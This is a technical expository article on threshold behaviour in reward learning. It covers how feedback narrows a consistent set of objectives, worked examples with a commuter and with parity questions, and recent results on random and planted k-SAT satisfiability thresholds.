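# Threshold behaviour in how much feedback is needed to pin down an intended objective

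## What does it mean for feedback to pin down an objective?

In reward learning, a branch of machine learning, a system works out its objective from human feedback instead of receiving it as a formula. The objective, or reward function, is a rule that scores outcomes or actions. Very many rules are possible at first, and feedback eliminates some of them. Enough feedback of the right kind leaves only a few, or one. How much is enough is an old question in statistics and learning theory. A narrower question is whether the uncertainty shrinks a little with each piece of feedback, or stays large for a long time and then collapses within a few more.

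Learning objectives from feedback is useful because many are hard to write down. Abbeel and Ng gave the example of driving in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, since it is difficult to state exactly how a driver should trade one consideration against another. Their learner infers the trade-offs by watching an expert drive, an approach called inverse reinforcement learning. In an early landmark, *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ng and Russell characterised all the rewards under which a given behaviour is optimal.

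When people can recognise good performance on a task but can't easily demonstrate it, they can compare attempts instead. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and asked which was better. Several hundred to several thousand answers per task, or between half an hour and five hours of human time, were enough to train simulated robots and agents that play Atari games. Comparisons later became standard feedback for language models. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes training on comparisons as one of several stages, alongside instruction tuning and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

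### The consistent set

Suppose a navigation app has to learn how a commuter trades time against money. The commuter's score for a trip is minus its cost in dollars, minus v times its length in minutes, where v is the unknown dollar value of a minute. The app asks whether the commuter would rather take the free road for 50 minutes or the toll road for 30 minutes and $4. The commuter picks the toll road, so saving 20 minutes is worth more than $4 and v is above $0.20. When the app asks again with a toll of $9, the commuter picks the free road, so v is below $0.45.

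The app can also observe which route the commuter takes. One morning there are three options: a free route that takes 50 minutes, a $3 route that takes 40 and a $7 route that takes 30. The commuter takes the 40-minute route. If that was the best choice given the commuter's own preferences, ten minutes are worth at least $3 and at most $4, so v lies between $0.30 and $0.40. This one demonstration gave the same information as two comparisons, because it ranked the chosen route above both alternatives.

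The candidate objectives v that agree with every answer and demonstration so far form the *consistent set*, which learning theorists call the version space. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) calls it the feasible set and defines it broadly enough to cover almost any kind of feedback. Each piece of feedback confines the true reward to some set of rewards, and the consistent set is the intersection of these sets.

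If the feedback contains no errors, the true objective is always in the intersection. Adding a constraint never enlarges the intersection, because it cannot bring a candidate back, but it may well leave the intersection unchanged. For example, if the app had then offered the 20 minutes for $2, every surviving v would have implied the same reply, so the reply would have ruled none of them out.

### Decisions over time, linear rewards and noisy answers

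Most of the theory describes the learner's surroundings as a *Markov decision process*, which consists of states, actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward for each step, and a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. For the commuter, the states are junctions and the actions are turns. A policy is a rule for choosing actions in every state. The return is the discounted sum of the rewards collected, and an optimal policy has the highest expected return. A comparison ranks two stretches of behaviour, or trajectories, usually by their return. An ideal demonstration shows an optimal policy, and the rewards consistent with it are those under which no other policy has a higher expected return.

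A common simplification is the *linear reward*, R(s) = w · φ(s), where φ(s) is a list of known features of state s and w is a list of unknown weights. In the commuter example, the features were time and money. *Value Alignment Verification* (Brown, Schneider and colleagues, 2020) points out that this assumption is less restrictive than it seems, because the features can be arbitrarily complicated functions of the state. Preferring trajectory A to trajectory B means that w · (Φ(A) − Φ(B)) ≥ 0, where Φ is the discounted sum of the features along a trajectory. Each such inequality rules out half of the space of weights, and the consistent set is whatever remains after all of them have been applied. The boundary between the two halves always passes through the origin, so doubling all the weights never changes an answer. This is why the example fixed the weight of a dollar at one. Rewards that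 differ only in scale are one case of a wider class of rewards that no amount of such data can separate.

People also make mistakes, and the usual model of their mistakes is the *Bradley–Terry model*. It gives the chance that a person prefers A to B as

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))),

where r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of the two options. Equal rewards give 50%, a gap of one gives 73% and a gap of three gives 95%. Only the gap matters, as Lambert notes: adding the same constant to every reward leaves all the chances as they were. Christiano and colleagues compared the formula to the Elo ratings of chess players. They also assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random, since people slip now and then even when one option is plainly better.

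Under the Bradley–Terry model of noisy answers, every answer is possible under every reward, so a single answer can make a candidate reward less probable but cannot rule it out. *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* (2018) treats noisy answers this way. Its learner keeps a probability distribution over all the candidates, whereas a noise-free learner would keep a set of the candidates not yet ruled out.

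The formula also leaves open what r should measure, and what feedback can reveal depends partly on that choice. Usually r is the sum of rewards along a trajectory. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) argue that people respond more to regret, which is how far a stretch of behaviour falls short of the best decisions available. For example, a car that is speeding towards a brick wall but hasn't hit it has collected more reward so far than one that has just scraped out of a crash, yet most people would rather be in the second car. Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited answers based on regret identify a reward with the right optimal behaviour, while answers based on summed reward sometimes fail to.

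### Three senses of "pinned down"

In the strictest sense, feedback pins down an objective when only one candidate is left. This definition makes sense when the candidates form a finite list. It doesn't work for the commuter, because v can be any real number and a finite number of yes-or-no comparisons will normally leave an interval of possible values.

Under a weaker definition, feedback pins down an objective when the error in the estimate is small. With v between $0.30 and $0.40 a minute, a guess of $0.35 is wrong by at most five cents a minute, which may be good enough even though infinitely many candidates remain.

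Feedback can also leave many candidates in place and still determine what to do. Suppose tomorrow's toll road saves 20 minutes for $12. Under every remaining v, those minutes are worth $8 or less, so the free road is best. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, build their theory around the idea that learning the exact reward is often unnecessary, because all the rewards that fit the data may lead to the same result in the application at hand. This holds only for that application. If the toll were $6.50, the best road would depend on which remaining candidate is true.

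The phrase "the same result" can mislead, because a reward can fit every demonstration and still leave behaviour open. Brown and colleagues illustrate this with a small grid of white and grey cells and a policy for moving around it. One reward consistent with the policy scores every cell zero. The policy is optimal under that reward, but so is every other policy, so a learner that adopted this reward could do anything. Brown and colleagues therefore define a narrower *aligned reward set*, which contains only rewards whose optimal policies are all optimal under the true reward. To settle behaviour, feedback has to remove the candidates outside this set, and demonstrations alone never remove the zero reward.

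### Sharp and gradual change

The vocabulary for abrupt change comes from the mathematics of random structures, which *Searching for (sharp) thresholds in random structures* (Perkins, 2024) surveys. In one example, each pair of n points is joined with probability p, independently of the other pairs. As p rises, the resulting graph becomes more likely to contain a triangle and more likely to be connected, with a path between any two points. Both properties are monotone, meaning that extra links can create them but cannot destroy them. For any such property, one can ask at what p its probability reaches one half. The width of the *scaling window* is how far p must rise to take that probability from nearly zero to nearly one.

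A threshold is *sharp* if, as the system grows, the width of the window shrinks toward zero as a fraction of the value at which the change happens. Otherwise it is *gradual*, or "coarse" in Perkins's term. Triangles, for example, appear gradually. When p = c/n and n is large, the chance of at least one triangle is about 1 − e^(−c³/6), so raising that chance from 10% to 90% means raising c from 0.86 to 2.4. This is nearly a threefold increase in p, however large the graph is. Connectedness has a sharp threshold, because the increase needed becomes proportionally smaller as the graph grows. When p = (ln n + c)/n, the chance that the graph is connected approaches e^(−e^(−c)), and raising it from 10% to 90% takes an increase in p of about 24% for a million points and 12% for a trillion.

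Sharpness describes what happens as size grows to infinity, so a sharp threshold can still look fairly wide at any finite size, as those last figures show.

Perkins passes on the rule of thumb that a property can be expected to have a sharp threshold unless it depends on some small part of the structure. Three links are enough to make a triangle, for example, while connectedness involves the whole graph. A leading case in the survey is random k-SAT, the problem of satisfying many random constraints that each rule out one setting of k yes-or-no variables.

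All this applies to reward learning, with the number of answers in place of p. With error-free feedback the consistent set never grows, so "only one candidate is left" is a monotone property of the data, meaning that once it is true, it stays true. "The answers determine this part of the objective" is monotone for the same reason.

### Twenty hidden values

Whether learning looks abrupt depends on what one plots. Suppose, for example, that an objective consists of 20 hidden yes-or-no values, such as whether a tenant cares about each of 20 features of a flat. That makes 2^20 = 1,048,576 candidates. For each question, the learner picks a random subset of the features and asks whether the number of yeses in it is even or odd. These questions are unrealistic, but they make the mathematics easy to follow. An answer is *independent* if it does not follow from earlier ones, and each independent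 answer rules out exactly half of the remaining candidates.

| Independent answers | Candidates left | Base-2 logarithm of that number | Chance that the answers settle a given feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,048,576 | 20 | 0% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 10 | 0.1% |
| 15 | 32 | 5 | 3% |
| 18 | 4 | 2 | 25% |
| 19 | 2 | 1 | 50% |
| 20 | 1 | 0 | 100% |

All three plots use the same learner, tenant and questions. On an ordinary axis, the number of candidates seems to collapse at the start, because the first answer eliminates half of them and the first ten eliminate 99.9%. The logarithm of that number falls in a straight line from start to finish. The chance of knowing a given feature stays almost flat for fifteen answers, then rises sharply over the last five.

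The last column follows the formula (2^m − 1)/(2^20 − 1), where m is the number of independent answers. Two answers can determine a third. If the number of yeses among features 1, 2 and 3 is even, and the number among features 2 and 3 is odd, then feature 1 must be a yes. In general, m independent answers reveal the parity (even or odd) of every subset that can be formed by combining the subsets in the questions. There are 2^m − 1 of these, leaving out the empty one, while the 20 features have 2^20 − 1 non-empty subsets in total. A single feature is a subset with one member, and because the questions are random, it is as likely as any other non-empty subset to be among those the learner can form. That probability is the ratio of the two counts, which gives the formula. Each new independent answer roughly doubles the number of known parities, but the first reveals only about one in a million,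 so even 18 answers reveal only a quarter of them.

After 19 answers, two candidates remain. They are no more alike than two lists filled in by tossing coins, so on average they disagree on about ten of the 20 features. The learner still doesn't know the correct values of those features, though one more answer would settle them all.

*Probability of Partially Decoding Network-Coded Messages* (Claridge and Chatzigeorgiou, 2016) proved a more general version of the formula for a telecommunications problem in which a receiver tries to recover data packets from random combinations of them. Its results matched simulations with 20 packets. *A Matroid Framework for Noncoherent Random Network Communications* (Gadouleau and Goupil, 2010) had earlier described the behaviour as zero-one, meaning that practically nothing can be decoded until nearly enough packets have arrived, and then everything can.

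The comparison case is a network that sends packets unmixed, which corresponds to asking about one feature at a time. Each new answer still halves the number of candidates, so the logarithm of that number falls along the same straight line. But now m answers settle exactly m features, so the chance that a given feature is settled is m/20, which rises steadily from the first answer. The number of remaining candidates therefore doesn't distinguish a learner that has settled half the features from one that has almost certainly settled none.

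By the definition above, the parity questions produce a sharp threshold and the single-feature questions a gradual change. With any number of features above 20, the parity learner still goes from a chance below 1% to certainty over the last seven independent answers, which become a vanishing share of the total as the number of features grows. The single-feature learner always needs 80% of the answers to get from 10% to 90%. Parity questions also have an advantage if the learner picks questions at random and may repeat them. Gadouleau and Goupil's results imply that a learner asking random parity questions gets fewer than two redundant answers on average before it knows everything. A learner asking about single features at random needs about 72 questions to cover all 20, because towards the end most questions are about features it has already covered.

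### What matters to someone who will act

Someone who will act on the learned objective needs to know how much loss an action could cause if another objective consistent with the feedback is the true one. The number of consistent objectives is a poor guide to this. Lazzati and Metelli formalise the potential loss by finding, for each available action, the largest loss it would incur under any reward in the consistent set, and then choosing the action whose largest loss is smallest. The worst-case loss of the chosen action measures how far the feedback falls short for that use.

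In the commuter's case, v is between $0.30 and $0.40 a minute, so the 20 minutes saved by the $6.50 toll road are worth between $6 and $8. Taking the toll road wastes at most 50 cents, while taking the free road could forgo $1.50. The app should therefore choose the toll road, and it can guarantee the 50-cent limit even though some of the surviving values of v favour the free road. Regan (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, chose questions to reduce this kind of worst-case regret and reached near-optimal policies without specifying the whole reward precisely.

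A small error in the estimate is a less reliable sign of good decisions. *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* rightly reports regret separately from the match between learned and true weights, because an error in a weight matters only to the extent that it changes decisions. Research on language models provides some evidence on a related measure, the share of answer pairs that a learned reward ranks correctly. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) cites several experiments in which more accurate reward models did not necessarily produce stronger language models after training. Accuracy scores on *RewardBench 2* (2025), however, strongly predicted how well a reward model would pick the best of several finished answers. When the reward model was used to train a language model, the outcome also depended on whether the two came from the same model lineage.

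The parity questions show how much the feedback a learner needs can depend on the decision it has to make. A learner that must act on feature 7, and guesses when it does not know, is right 51.6% of the time after 15 independent answers and 75% of the time after 19. If the decision depended on the parity of the first subset in the series, the learner would be certain after one answer, even though 524,288 candidates would remain.

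## What happens to the solutions of random k-SAT as constraints are added?

In random k-SAT, random constraints rule out candidates until none is left. Perkins's survey treats the model as a leading case of a sharp threshold. The solutions form a consistent set, and mathematicians know a good deal about how that set changes before it becomes empty.

A k-SAT formula has n yes-or-no variables, such as whether a tenant cares about each of n features of a flat. Each *clause* forbids one of the 2^k ways of setting k of the variables. With k = 3, a clause might forbid "garden yes, lift no, view yes". The same clause can be written as a list of alternatives, "not garden, or lift, or not view", where each alternative is called a literal. The clause holds if at least one literal is true. In a random formula with m clauses, each clause's variables and forbidden combination are drawn uniformly at random,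 independently of the other clauses. A solution is an assignment of values that satisfies all m clauses, and the density α = m/n is the number of clauses per variable.

### The average number of solutions

Any fixed assignment satisfies a random clause with probability 1 − 2^−k, because the clause forbids only one of the 2^k combinations. The clauses are independent, so the assignment satisfies all of them with probability (1 − 2^−k)^m. There are 2^n assignments, which makes the expected number of solutions

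E[Z] = 2^n (1 − 2^−k)^m.

By Markov's inequality, the probability that a formula has at least one solution cannot exceed the average number of solutions. For k = 3, this average equals (2 · (7/8)^α)^n. When α exceeds ln 2 / ln(8/7), about 5.19, the quantity in brackets is less than one, so the average shrinks exponentially as n grows and almost no large formula has a solution. Gamarnik (2026), in *The satisfiability conjecture for random k-SAT formulas*, uses the same count to show that for any k the transition comes before 2^k clauses per variable.

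This first-moment count is correct, but solutions to random 3-SAT disappear at a density near 4.267, well below its upper bound of 5.19. At density 4.5, the count gives an average of about 10^40 solutions for 1,000 variables, although large instances at that density almost never have any.

An average can behave like this if a few formulas have enormous numbers of solutions. If one formula in a million had a billion solutions and the others had none, the average would be 1,000. In random 3-SAT at density 4.5, a variable appears in 13.5 clauses on average, and the number of those that favour yes is random. In a few formulas, most variables happen to appear in clauses that strongly favour one value. Giving these variables their favoured values makes many literals true at once, so such formulas have far more solutions than usual. They are exponentially rare, but they have exponentially many extra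 solutions, enough to dominate the average.

The average number of solutions overstates the typical number even when there are few clauses. *The random k-SAT Gibbs uniqueness threshold revisited*, a 2025 paper on sparse formulas, compares the exponential growth rate of the average with an expression that gives the typical growth rate at low densities. For every k of at least 3, the average's rate is strictly higher than this expression at every positive density, though the two are close.

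### A sharp threshold that might have moved

Satisfiability is a monotone property, since an extra clause can remove solutions but never create them. The probability that a random formula has a solution therefore falls as clauses are added, but monotonicity alone doesn't guarantee that the fall is sharp. For example, containing a triangle is also a monotone property of graphs, yet its probability in a random graph rises gradually as edges are added.

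The rule of thumb that gradual thresholds come from small local structures rests on a theorem Friedgut proved in 1999. Contradictions in random k-SAT are not local. A contradiction among 3-clauses takes at least eight clauses, because each forbids only an eighth of all assignments, and at a fixed density a random formula very rarely has eight clauses on the same three variables. Larger contradictions that involve only a few variables are also rare. Friedgut concluded that random k-SAT has a sharp threshold for every fixed k.

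For each k there is a sequence of densities α(n) such that, for any ε > 0, a random formula with density below α(n) − ε has a solution with high probability (meaning with probability tending to one as n grows), and one with density above α(n) + ε has none with high probability. For example, the densities at which the chance of a solution falls below 90% and below 10% become arbitrarily close as n grows (Vorobyev, 2026, *An upper bound of 4.268 for the random 3-SAT satisfiability threshold*).

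Friedgut's theorem left open whether α(n) converges as n grows. The transition could still have been at 4.2 for some values of n and at 4.25 for others, however large n became. The claim that α(n) converges to a constant became known as the satisfiability conjecture. Chvátal and Reed stated it in 1992 and proved it for k = 2, where the constant is one clause per variable.

One approach to the conjecture was to measure the width of the transition. Abbe and Montanari's *On the concentration of the number of solutions* (2010) studied how much the solution count varies between formulas. This work led to a criterion that the transition must converge if it is spread over at most about n/(log n)^(1+δ) clauses, for some fixed δ > 0. The best bound from Friedgut's method, n/log log n, was too weak to meet this criterion and stood for more than 25 years. In August 2026, Carenini's *The Scaling Window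 of Random k-SAT* reduced the bound to n/log n, which is still slightly too large.

### Where the threshold lies

Ding, Sly and Sun had already proved the conjecture for all sufficiently large k, in work they presented at a conference in 2015. Their theorem also locates the threshold at 2^k ln 2 − (1 + ln 2)/2, up to an error that vanishes as k grows, as stated in *Fast Almost-Uniform Sampling of Random k-SAT Solutions* (2026). They did not say how large k must be, but Achlioptas and Vorobyev note in *The random k-SAT threshold is at most the survey propagation prediction* (2026) that the upper-bound half of the argument, as written, needs k to be at least 3,269.

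Later in 2026, Carenini proved the conjecture for every k of at least 3 in *A polynomial scaling window for random k-SAT*, by bounding the width tightly enough to meet Abbe and Montanari's criterion. OpenAI followed shortly afterwards with a different proof, found by one of its internal models. Panchenko (2026) then gave a third proof in *The satisfiability threshold for random K-SAT and the zero-temperature Mézard-Parisi formula*, building on ideas from both. Random 3-SAT therefore has a fixed threshold, but these proofs don't calculate its value.

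The figure of 4.267 comes from the cavity method, a non-rigorous technique that physicists developed for disordered magnets. It works by calculating the effect of adding one more variable to a very large system. The method predicts that solutions near the threshold fall into clusters, or groups of similar solutions that lie far from other groups. This suggests counting clusters instead of solutions to avoid the misleading average. The predicted threshold is the density at which the typical number of clusters stops being exponentially large. Ding, Sly and Sun showed that this prediction is exact for large k.

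For small k, mathematicians have proved half of the prediction. Vorobyev showed in October 2026 that random 3-SAT formulas at density 4.268 with high probability have no solution. The proof replaces clauses one at a time with constraints on single variables. Coin tosses take the place of two of a clause's three literals, and the remaining literal has to be true only if both tosses come up "false". An inequality bounds the effect of each replacement on a measure of the fewest clauses an assignment can violate. Once only single-variable constraints remain, one can choose each variable's value separately, so the problem reduces to a finite calculation. The calculation shows that even the best assignment for the original formula violates a number of clauses proportional to n.

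In November, Achlioptas and Vorobyev lowered the upper bound for 3-SAT to 4.26678429403 and proved that the threshold is no higher than the physicists' value for every k ≥ 3. The table compares their bounds with the first-moment count, in clauses per variable.

| k | Average number of solutions falls below one | Proved upper bound on the threshold (rounded) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5.191 | 4.267 | 0.92 |
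| 4 | 10.740 | 9.932 | 0.81 |
| 5 | 21.832 | 21.117 | 0.72 |
| 7 | 88.376 | 87.785 | 0.59 |
| 10 | 709.436 | 708.915 | 0.52 |

As k grows, the difference approaches half a clause per variable, while the threshold roughly doubles each time k increases by one. The simple count is therefore a poor estimate when each constraint rules out an eighth of the assignments (k = 3), but a very good one when each rules out about a thousandth (k = 10).

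Lower bounds have improved much more slowly. The best known for 3-SAT is 3.52, which Hajiaghayi and Sorkin proved in *The Satisfiability Threshold of Random 3-SAT Is at Least 3.52* and which Kaporis, Kirousis and Lalas reached independently. Vorobyev notes that Hajiaghayi and Sorkin left a rigorous justification of their numerical calculations to future work. Such bounds come from showing that a procedure that sets variables step by step finds a solution. The earliest procedures gave 1.63 and then 3.003. The proved range for 3-SAT runs from 3.52 to just under 4.267, and it is still open whether the threshold equals the upper end.

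### Variables frozen in every solution

OpenAI's proof depends on how many individual variables the clauses fix, which also matters for learning. A variable is *frozen* if it takes the same value in every solution. For the tenant, a frozen variable would be a feature that the clauses fix, even if they leave other features undecided.

The number of frozen variables determines how likely the next clause is to make the formula unsatisfiable. A new clause removes all the remaining solutions only if all k of its variables are frozen, each at the value that makes its literal false. When f of the n variables are frozen, a random clause does this with probability (f/(2n))^k, ignoring a negligible correction for repeated variables. The factor of two arises because a literal on a frozen variable is as likely to be true as false.

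A formula with many frozen variables is therefore unlikely to stay satisfiable for long as clauses are added. If a tenth of the variables in a 3-SAT formula are frozen, each new clause has at least a 1 in 8,000 chance of making the formula unsatisfiable. Frozen variables stay frozen for as long as solutions remain, so the formula should stay satisfiable for at most 8,000 more clauses on average. Adding 8,000 clauses raises the density by 0.008 in a formula with a million variables, and by 0.000008 in one with a billion.

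Gamarnik's exposition of the OpenAI proof gives a stronger bound than this simple argument. Averaged over all clause counts from zero to 2^(k+1)n, the expected number of frozen variables is at most a constant times n^(1/k). For k = 3, the bound grows as the cube root of n, so with a million variables it is 100 times an unspecified constant. As a share of all variables, it tends to zero as n grows.

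Gamarnik counts an unsatisfiable formula as having no frozen variables, and the average includes densities above the threshold, where nearly all formulas are unsatisfiable. This can lower the average, but leaving out those densities changes only the constant, because the densities below the threshold make up a fixed fraction of the range. A limitation is that the bound is an average, so it allows many variables to be frozen in a narrow band of densities.

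The rest of the proof in effect uses the bound twice. Let H be the number of clauses in a growing formula just before it loses its last solution. If few variables are frozen, deleting one clause seldom postpones the contradiction by much, so the variance of H is at most a constant times n^(1+2/k). For k = 3, H therefore typically varies by no more than about n^(5/6) clauses, a share of the total that vanishes as n grows. This gives another proof of sharpness, which does not need Friedgut's theorem. The calculation does not prove sharpness for k = 2, because the variance bound then allows H to vary by order n.

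To show that the location of the transition converges, the proof compares one large formula with two separate smaller ones at the same density. It replaces the clauses of the large formula, one by one, with clauses confined to one half of the variables or the other. Suppose 10% of the variables are frozen in one half and 30% in the other. An unconfined 3-clause draws from all the variables, of which 20% are frozen, and a frozen variable has the wrong value for the clause half the time. The clause therefore causes a contradiction with probability 0.1^3, or 0.1%. For a confined clause the probability is 0.05^3 in one half and 0.15^3 in the other, which averages 0.175%. Confinement never lowers the risk, because the average of two cubes is at least the cube of the average. Apart from small errors, then, the transition for the large formula cannot come earlier than it does for both of the smaller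 ones. A bounded sequence of locations with this property must converge if the errors shrink quickly enough.

### How the solutions break apart

Although most variables stay free across the full set of solutions, the arrangement of the solutions changes long before the formula becomes unsatisfiable. The cavity method predicts a sequence of stages. At low clause densities, almost all solutions belong to one connected region, where changing one variable at a time can lead from any solution to any other without violating a clause. At the clustering threshold, this region splits into exponentially many clusters, each with a tiny share of the solutions. At the condensation threshold, a small number of clusters begin to hold nearly all the solutions. Variables can also freeze within a cluster, meaning that they have the same value in every solution in it.

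*Single-Variable Connectivity in Random k-SAT* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) proves much of this for sufficiently large k. The changes occur at densities of the form (2^k/k)(ln k + ln ln k + c), where the small number c sets the exact density.

| Value of c | What Wang and colleagues proved for large k |
|---|---|
| Below about 0.87 | Changes of one variable at a time connect almost all solutions |
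| Above about 0.87 | In a random solution, the values of distant variables carry information about a typical variable |
| Above about 0.96 | The solutions split into widely separated regions, each with an exponentially small share |
| Below about 1 | A typical solution allows any variable to be reversed by a number of changes of order log n |
| Above about 1 | Reversing most variables of a typical solution requires changing a number of variables proportional to n |

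For large k, all of this happens well below the satisfiability threshold, the density at which solutions vanish. If k = 100 were large enough for the theorems to apply, every density in the table would be 10% or 11% of that threshold. The connected region breaks up somewhere between 0.87 and 0.96, but exactly where is still unknown. The theorems don't cover 3-SAT. They also don't prove condensation, which the cavity method predicts much closer to the satisfiability threshold.

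The change near c = 1 is the onset of freezing within clusters. For example, in a solution where garden is no, lift is no and view is yes, the clause "not garden, or lift, or not view" is satisfied only by its first literal. Changing garden to yes would violate the clause unless lift or view changed too, and that change might violate another clause, which would then need repair. Below c ≈ 1, such a chain of repairs can end after a number of steps that grows only like log n. At higher densities, most variables belong to a large set in which each variable is held in place by a clause whose variables are all in the set, so a chain of repairs that starts there cannot end quickly. Wang and colleagues call a variable *rigid* when every solution that reverses it differs from the original on a number of variables proportional to n.

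For c between about 0.96 and 1, the solutions are separated but not rigid. They lie in regions so far apart that moving from one to another by changing one variable at a time must at some point violate a number of clauses proportional to n. Yet any one variable in a typical solution can be reversed with a few adjustments, without leaving the region. A learner could thus face candidates that have split into distant groups, where knowing the right group would not settle any particular feature.

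Above c ≈ 1, most variables of a typical solution are rigid, and Wang and colleagues prove that this remains so up to a density of 2^k(ln 2 − 1/ln k), which is close to the satisfiability threshold when k is very large. This is consistent with Gamarnik's bound, by which the share of frozen variables is close to zero at most densities, because a variable can be frozen within each cluster but not across the whole set of solutions. For example, the tenant might care about the garden in every solution of one cluster and in no solution of another. Someone who knew which cluster contained the tenant's values would know most of those values, but the clauses alone do not determine the cluster.

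### From exponentially many solutions to none

As constraints are added to a random k-SAT formula, the number of solutions almost never shrinks to a handful and then to one before it reaches zero, whereas with the parity questions it did.

If a large random 3-SAT formula with density α has a solution, the number of solutions grows at least exponentially with the number of variables n, because some variables appear in no clause. The probability that a given variable appears in no clause is about e^(−3α). At density 4.267 this is 2.8 in a million, so a formula with a billion variables has around 2,800 such variables. Each can be true or false in any solution, which doubles the number of solutions, so a formula with any solution has at least about 2^2,800 of them. This lower bound is crude because it ignores every other source of freedom.

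A single added clause then reduces the number of solutions to zero. All the remaining solutions assign the same values to the clause's three variables, and the clause forbids that combination. As n grows, the probability that the formula ever has exactly one solution tends to zero.

The parity learner did reach a single candidate because all the answers came from a tenant with definite values, so they could never rule out the candidate that matched those values. The clauses of a random k-SAT formula are not chosen to fit any one assignment, and the threshold is the density at which they begin to contradict one another. Panchenko proves that, at any fixed density above the threshold, with high probability every assignment violates at least some fixed fraction of the clauses. Planted formulas never become contradictory, because their clauses are all chosen to agree with one hidden solution.

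## Does the k-SAT threshold carry over to data produced by a real objective?

Random constraints empty the consistent set at the k-SAT threshold. Truthful answers can't, but they might still shrink it abruptly around the true objective.

The matching mathematical model is the *planted model*. *Concept Learning in the Wild* (2024) defines it for 3-SAT as picking an assignment of yes or no to every variable, then drawing random clauses from those the assignment satisfies. Suppose the tenant wants a garden and a view but no lift. Of the eight possible clauses on these three features, only the one that forbids exactly this combination can't appear, and the other seven are equally likely. The learner must work out the hidden assignment from the clauses.

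*Conditional Random Fields, Planted Constraint Satisfaction, and Entropy Concentration* (Abbe and Montanari, 2013) treats each clause as a noisy observation of the hidden values. All the solutions of a planted formula are equally likely to be the hidden one, so the learner's remaining uncertainty, in bits, is the base-2 logarithm of the number of solutions. Eight clauses are possible on any three given variables, and knowing the hidden values rules out one of them. A 3-clause therefore supplies at most log₂ 8 − log₂ 7, or about 0.1926 bits, on average. With n variables and m clauses, the average uncertainty is at least n − 0.1926m bits. For 1,000 variables at density 4.267, where ordinary random formulas stop having solutions, that is at least 178 bits, so the typical planted formula still has a very large number of solutions.

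Planting also changes which formulas are likely. Abbe and Edwards (2018), in *Concentration of the number of solutions of random planted CSPs*, note that planting generates a formula with probability proportional to its number of solutions. This favours the rare formulas with enormous numbers of solutions, the same ones that make the first-moment count misleading for random 3-SAT.

### Quiet planting

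For some kinds of constraint, planting a solution barely changes the properties of a random problem. In *Hiding Quiet Solutions in Random Constraint Satisfaction Problems*, Krzakala and Zdeborová (2009) studied graph colouring, where linked points must have different colours. They gave each point a random colour and then added random links between points of different colours. According to the cavity method, the resulting graph has the same properties as one with completely random links, up to a certain number of links. They called this *quiet planting*.

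Coja-Oghlan, Kapetanopoulos and Müller (2018), in *The replica symmetric phase of random constraint satisfaction problems*, proved the prediction for a broad class of symmetric problems. The class includes colouring and *not-all-equal SAT*, in which each clause forbids a combination and its mirror image, such as "garden yes, lift no, view yes" and "garden no, lift yes, view no". Three of the six remaining combinations include a garden and three don't, so the clause alone gives no information about the garden. The theorem requires every constraint to be balanced in this way, and k-SAT clauses aren't.

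The theorem places the change at the condensation threshold, where, in the physicists' picture, a few clusters begin to hold nearly all the solutions. Below it, any property that holds for almost all ordinary instances also holds for almost all planted ones, and vice versa, so no procedure can reliably tell whether an instance contains a planted solution, however long it runs. The planted solution also doesn't stand out among the others. In not-all-equal SAT, it agrees with a randomly chosen solution on about half the variables, which is no better than guessing. Above the threshold, a procedure can distinguish planted from ordinary instances, but it takes exponential time.

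Below condensation, each not-all-equal clause on three variables still removes about a quarter of the remaining candidates. *Reweighted belief propagation and quiet planting for random K-SAT* (Krzakala, Mézard and Zdeborová, 2012) gives a formula that places the transition at 1.5 clauses per variable in this case. With 1,000 features, the first 1,500 clauses would cut the number of candidates from 2^1000 to about 2^377, but the learner could still only guess whether two randomly chosen features have the same value. The parity questions behaved in much the same way.

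Coja-Oghlan, Krzakala and colleagues (2016) proved in *Information-theoretic thresholds from the cavity method* that learning can begin at such a point. In one of their problems, the learner has to recover the groups in a network whose members link to other groups more often than to their own. With three or more groups, no algorithm beats guessing until the average number of links per member passes a threshold. Above that threshold some algorithm does, though it may be impractically slow. For symmetric constraints that penalise violations without forbidding them, they showed that the data begin to carry a substantial trace of the hidden solution exactly at the condensation threshold of the unplanted problem.

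The satisfiability threshold also matters here, at least in the picture that Krzakala and Zdeborová derived for graph colouring. Past condensation, the cluster around the hidden colouring holds more solutions than all the other clusters together. The last of those other clusters disappears when the graph has as many links as would make an ordinary random graph uncolourable. The satisfiability threshold is therefore the point where truthful data have eliminated every candidate unrelated to the truth, though many candidates close to the truth remain.

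Learning can begin at a definite density without a jump. Krzakala, Mézard and Zdeborová made planting quiet in k-SAT by choosing clauses with many true literals less often. For k = 4, their calculations predict that agreement with the hidden solution jumps from zero to a substantial level at density 8.40. For k = 3, they predict that agreement grows continuously from zero, starting at density 2.99. Coja-Oghlan, Kapetanopoulos and Müller later proved that this kind of planting is quiet up to the condensation threshold.

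### Why planted 3-SAT is gradual

In standard planted 3-SAT, even the first clauses carry information about single variables. The three literals in a satisfied clause can't all be false, which leaves seven possible patterns of true and false. Any given literal is true in four of them, so it has a 4/7 (57%) chance of being true. If "garden" appears without a "not" in a clause, the tenant probably wants a garden.

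A learner can add up these hints by counting whether each variable appears more often with or without a "not". At density α, the correct value leads by 3α/7 clauses on average. For large n, guessing by this count gets 59% of the variables right at density 1, 69% at density 4.267 and 78% at density 10. In *Hiding solutions in random satisfiability problems*, Barthel, Hartmann and colleagues compared this bias to an external field acting on a magnet and found no phase transition at any density in their calculations.

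The transition came back when they changed the proportions of the seven clause types so that literals were true only half the time. For a range of such mixtures, they predicted that the share of frozen variables jumps from zero to between 72% and 94% at a density of about 4.25. The balance of true and false literals therefore affects whether the transition occurs, even when every clause forbids just one combination.

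Another reason standard planted 3-SAT is gradual is that even a learner that makes perfect use of the clauses can't settle a variable whose value could change without violating a clause. A variable can change this way unless it supplies the only true literal in some clause, in which case *Concept Learning in the Wild* says that it *supports* the clause.

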